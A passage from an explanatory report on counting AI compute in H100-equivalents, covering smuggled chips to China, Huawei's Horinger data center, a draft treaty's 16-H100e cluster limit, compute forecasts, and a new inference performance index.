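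Counting smuggled chips in H100e changes the trend more than the total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. Measured in H100e, the smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000, because smugglers had moved on from A100s and H100s to Blackwells. The H100e trend is more useful for policy, but it depends on a guess that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells.

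The median would be about a third of China's computing power. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal, and a count of chips in China leaves these out. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's total when the rented chips are included.

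### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images help check how much computing power individual Chinese sites have. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the Horinger roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. The estimate for four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts in total, and three of the four appeared to be running.

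To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. They count a 910C as 0.76 H100e, so Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's total, or about 3% to 12% if only the uncertainty in Horinger's total is counted.

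The number format adds further uncertainty. The 0.76 figure holds at 8 bits only if the 910C doubles its speed at that precision, as Epoch AI has assumed. Without the doubling, each chip would count as 0.38 and Horinger would fall to about 40,000 H100e. A 4-bit comparison would also widen the gap, making Colossus 2 roughly 28 to 42 times as large as Horinger, because Colossus 2 runs on Blackwells, which are two to three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

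A single site can't represent a whole country, but Horinger is probably among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. A production forecast supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

A proposed treaty also uses the unit. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would require any cluster with more than 16 H100e to operate in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller clusters could run unmonitored.

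MIRI defines an H100e as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. (Sixteen H100s also have a combined speed of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, so the two numbers are easy to confuse.) Epoch AI's 8-bit rule gives the same count for most chips, but a site near the limit could pass under one definition and fail under another:

| Site | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
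| 16 H100s | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 TPU v4s | 27.8 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| 6 GB300s | 15.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |

The TPU site would need monitoring under MIRI's definition but not under Epoch AI's. The GB300s are harder to classify because they are under the limit by the 16-bit half of MIRI's definition but over it by the TPP half. Few sites would benefit from this difference, since a standard server with eight B300s exceeds the limit in all three columns, at about 18 H100e in two of them and more by TPP. A treaty would still need to name one rate, because an owner could otherwise choose whichever gave the lower count.

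### Forecasts of the world total

Forecasters use H100e to project how much computing power future AI developers will have. The best-known example is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. Based on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, it projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year, increasing tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027 to 100 million H100e.

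So far the forecast has held up well. Starting from 10 million H100e in March 2025, it implies about 18 million at the end of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million by then. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow 2.24 times a year, almost exactly the forecast pace. Epoch AI's sales trend gives a similar total. If companies bought 10 million H100e in 2025 and purchases grow 2.5 times a year, they will buy 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027, bringing the stock to roughly 107 million. A slowdown in 2027 would leave the stock well short of 100 million, because most of the growth is still to come.

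Using a different number format could make the date earlier. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e at 8 bits but 3.8 by TPP, and chips like it will make up much of the stock by 2027. A forecast of 100 million H100e is therefore testable only if the forecaster and the person checking it use the same conversion rate.

### How much the leading labs use

AI 2027 predicted that computing power would become concentrated in the leading AI companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five American labs with the most computing power together used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

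Here the choice of total matters more than the conversion to H100e. The 20 million H100e are chips sold, some of which were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of the larger total or 14% of the smaller. The later medians for all five labs add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% or 51%. "Less than half" is probably right, but it depends on chips being installed quickly.

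The labs' share may grow quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. In Epoch AI's example, two labs together start with 20% of the total, and they and the world's stock keep growing at those rates. The labs' share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

After that, the labs could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double that spending annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The argument depends on the gap between the two growth rates lasting, not on an exact count of H100e, and Epoch AI cautions that the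 data are too limited to establish stable trends.

### From a stock of chips to a training run

A stock in H100e is a speed, while the size of a training run is a total number of operations. Converting one into the other takes three assumptions, about the share of chips in the run, how long it lasts and what fraction of their peak speed the chips reach (utilisation):

training compute = H100e × share × peak rate of an H100 × utilisation × seconds

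Take the 1.74 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025. Suppose OpenAI put a quarter of them into one run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assumed:

1.74 × 10^6 × 0.25 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP

That result assumes training at 8 bits. At 16 bits, the H100's peak rate halves, which lowers the result to about 1.3 × 10^27. This matters in practice because most models in 2025 still used 16-bit formats, according to the Institute for Progress.

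The share of chips used for the training run is usually the least certain input. A lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and chips at distant sites are hard to combine in one run. If the share could be anything from 5% to 50%, the duration 60 to 180 days and the utilisation 30% to 50%, the estimated training compute at 8-bit precision ranges from about 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, a factor of 50. A lab's chip stock in H100e can therefore put an upper limit on its largest training run, but it is a poor guide to the run's actual size.

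The formula is more informative for a small cluster whose owner uses every chip. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that limit at 16-bit precision, or about two and a half at 8-bit.

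## What the unit misses, and the inference index of November 2026

A count in H100-equivalents describes how fast chips could calculate if nothing slowed them down. In practice, they wait for data from memory and from each other, and imperfect software wastes some of their time. Epoch AI calls the unit "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper" on its *AI Chip Sales* page, but still considers operations per second the single most useful measure, because performing operations is the basic purpose of an AI chip. That argument is stronger for training, where chips process many pieces of text in parallel, than for inference.

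### Why memory often limits inference

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of a user's input together and store intermediate results for each one. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the stored results from memory. Fetching the weights once can serve many users, but each user has separate stored results.

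Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives formulas for both stages and applies them to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. At 4 bits per weight the model takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes (TB) per second, so one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes. For 100 users, each with 8,000 tokens of input, the formulas give:

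| Stage, for 100 users | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens each | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Decoding, 1,000 tokens each | 30 ms | 918 ms |

A chip can do arithmetic and access memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while memory access limits decoding, during which the arithmetic units are busy only 3% of the time. A chip with twice the H100e but the same memory would therefore not generate the answers any faster.

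Providers can use some of that idle time to process new users' input while they decode other users' answers. With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit again. Epoch AI puts the crossover at about 870 users per rack for these requests, and at 130 if each input has 25,000 tokens. (Its article gives the arithmetic of decoding as 0.3 ms per user in one place and 0.5 in another. The lower value would move the first crossover to about 1,090.)

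### The H200 and the H20

The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its memory at 141 GB and 4.8 TB per second, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB per second for the H100. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, but its memory delivers 4 TB per second.

Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits. For every token it must read 70 GB and perform about 140 billion operations per user, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Leaving out the stored context, the times at peak rates are:

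| Chip | H100e | Reading the weights | Arithmetic per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms |
| H200 | 1 | 14.6 ms | 0.07 ms |
| H20 | 0.15 | 17.5 ms | 0.47 ms |

With one user, the H20 generates text about 20% faster than the H100. As more users share the chip, the time spent reading data stays the same, but the amount of arithmetic grows. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users, and with 300 or more the H20 produces only 0.15 times as much text as the H100, in line with its H100e rating. With long contexts, the H20 would keep its lead up to a higher number of users, because each chip would have more data to read.

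The H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as an H100 on the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, though its memory is only 1.43 times as fast. Its larger memory probably explains much of the remaining gain. After loading the model in the example above, an H100 has 10 GB left for users' contexts and an H200 has 71 GB, so the H200 can serve many more users at once.

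Epoch AI therefore also tracks the total memory bandwidth of all the chips sold. That total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for computing power in the same analysis. To calculate it, Epoch AI multiplies each model's quarterly sales by its bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the H100 and the H200. Epoch AI estimated the split from six pieces of evidence, which suggest that the H200's share rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in early 2025. Some chips also come in versions with different bandwidths, but the annual growth factor stays between 4.0 and 4.5 whichever versions Epoch AI assumes.

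*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that measuring bandwidth also misses some chips. Epoch AI counts high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor, so their chips would add nothing to the total. But a Groq chip can move 150 TB of data per second, almost 19 times as much as Nvidia's B200.

### Networking and software

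The largest models do not fit on one chip, so several chips must share the work and exchange data for every token. Nvidia's standard servers connect eight chips at full speed, while its NVL72 racks connect 72. The number matters because each group of connected chips needs its own copy of the model.

Kimi K2.6 can illustrate the effect. Suppose each user has 128,000 tokens of stored context, about 4.5 GB, and expects 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's analysis. Each group of chips must have room for the model and all the contexts, and must read everything 35 times a second. If the memory runs at its peak rate and the chips spend no time on prefill or communication, the limits are:

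| Group | H100e per chip | Users per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 1.0 | 4 |
| 8 H200s | 1.0 | 17 |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 | 37 |
| 72 GB300s | 2.5 | 49 |

A GB300 serves about 13 times as many users as an H100 here, although its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast and its memory only 2.4 times as fast. The eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, and the model leaves only 140 GB for contexts, while the GB300 rack has more than 20 TB left for them.

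Even on identical hardware, software can change the output by a factor of two or three. The Decoder reported that Nvidia improved its result 2.7-fold through software alone in one round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's B200s, the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and beat every comparable published result for GB300s. doubleAI sells this kind of optimisation, but the gain is in line with the MLPerf result.

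Output per GPU-hour also depends on how a provider stores users' contexts. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius replayed coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. The server produced 3.7 times as much output per GPU-hour when it could keep contexts on shared flash storage. Without that storage, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the same sessions.

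Chips also fall short of their specifications for less visible reasons, such as delays in scheduling work. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with another 5 milliseconds of delay per token. The 30% figure also reflects time spent sending data between chips, which the formulas do not model separately.

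### The Inference Performance Index

On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI published a separate measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), by Jason Li, describes the index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index estimates how much work each chip can handle in agentic use, where a model works through a task in many steps and often calls other software. It uses the GB300 as its reference chip, so it measures capacity in GB300-equivalents.

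By this measure, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, but it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits. So 100,000 H100s are about equal to 40,000 GB300s in H100e, but to only about 4,000 on the index.

The index also rates a GB300 in a group of 72 at about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight. The two chips use the same silicon design, and the GB300 counts for only about 11% more in H100e, so most of that advantage comes from the larger group. Networking explains only part of the GB300's 25-fold gain over the H100, because dividing 25 by 1.9 still leaves a factor of about 13 between a B300 and an H100. Larger memory probably explains much of that, and the newer chips' 4-bit mode may add to it.

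Any such index has to assume how fast each user's answer should arrive, because a machine can serve many users slowly or a few quickly. In results published by MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total was only 804, a sixtieth as much.

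On November 18, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. He compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in computing power at 8 bits, which means that the average H100e became about 1.8 times as useful for agentic inference within a year. In a fleet of only H100s and GB300s, this would happen if the GB300s' share of the total H100e rose from 40% to 80%. The real fleet is more varied, but a shift towards newer chips can raise inference capacity much faster than the total in H100e grows.

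### Comparing the index with measurements

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures a similar kind of capacity on real machines. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions and finds how many a system can run at once while meeting targets for output speed and the wait before the first token. According to Forkast, Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia and released it in June 2026.

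Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports the first results. A GB300 ran 57.5 agents, about 41 times as many as an H200, which ran 1.4. That works out to 4,140 agents on a rack of 72 GB300s and 11 on a server of eight H200s. Per megawatt, the ratio falls to about 24 (61,400 agents against 2,600) because a GB300 uses more power.

These results support the index's main finding that inference capacity has improved far more than arithmetic speed, but they do not confirm the figure of 25. AgentPerf's ratio is higher even though it compares the GB300 with an H200, which should handle inference better than the H100 in Epoch AI's comparison. However, the index models several aspects of a chip's performance, while AgentPerf measures a whole system with its software. The AgentPerf results also come from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as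 Nvidia explains. At 4 bits each, its 1.6 trillion weights would fill 800 GB of the 1,128 GB on eight H200s and leave little room for agents' contexts, so a smaller model would probably narrow the gap.

Another benchmark shows how much the ratio depends on the model. AgentX, from SemiAnalysis, is based on sessions that users of the coding agent Claude Code agreed to share. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published records omit the prompts and code but keep the length and timing of each request. Nvidia reports that on this benchmark, GB300s produce up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200s with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each, too much for one server of eight H200s. Splitting the model across servers means using slower connections, which probably explains much of the difference.

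The index is therefore a better guide than H100e to how many agents a fleet can run, but its ratios are less stable. If typical models get larger, or if better software makes old chips more useful, a GB300 could count as 15 H100s or 50. The GB300's H100e rating will stay at 2.5, and anyone can check it against a datasheet. The index also does not rate chips for training, where arithmetic speed remains more relevant, although reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, includes a lot of inference.

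### Estimating output in tokens

Epoch AI's "compute crunch" analysis, published in May 2026, avoids equivalents altogether and estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It covers 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, all that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72, with answers of 1,000 tokens:

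| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 2,300 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 700 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 60 |

The last column divides the output by the chips' combined 8.6 million H100e. The same hardware produces 40 times as many tokens with short inputs as with long ones, so converting a count in H100e into tokens requires knowing the workload. The estimates for long inputs also depend on how much earlier work a provider can reuse. Agents often resend nearly the same context at each step, and a provider that has kept it in memory can skip most of the prefill.

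Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length. That is slower than the 4.6-fold growth Li found, partly because the May analysis starts with chips that are already in large groups and so leaves out the gain from replacing older servers with NVL72 racks.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at how many tokens employees at Apple and Meta may use and applied those rates to all software engineers who use AI daily, which gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, though some of those tokens come from small, cheap models.

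With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce five times as many tokens as the highest estimate of demand. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, that margin would disappear in about a year and a half. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the supply of 500 million tokens per second is already within the range of estimated demand, so a shortage would probably affect coding agents and other long tasks first.
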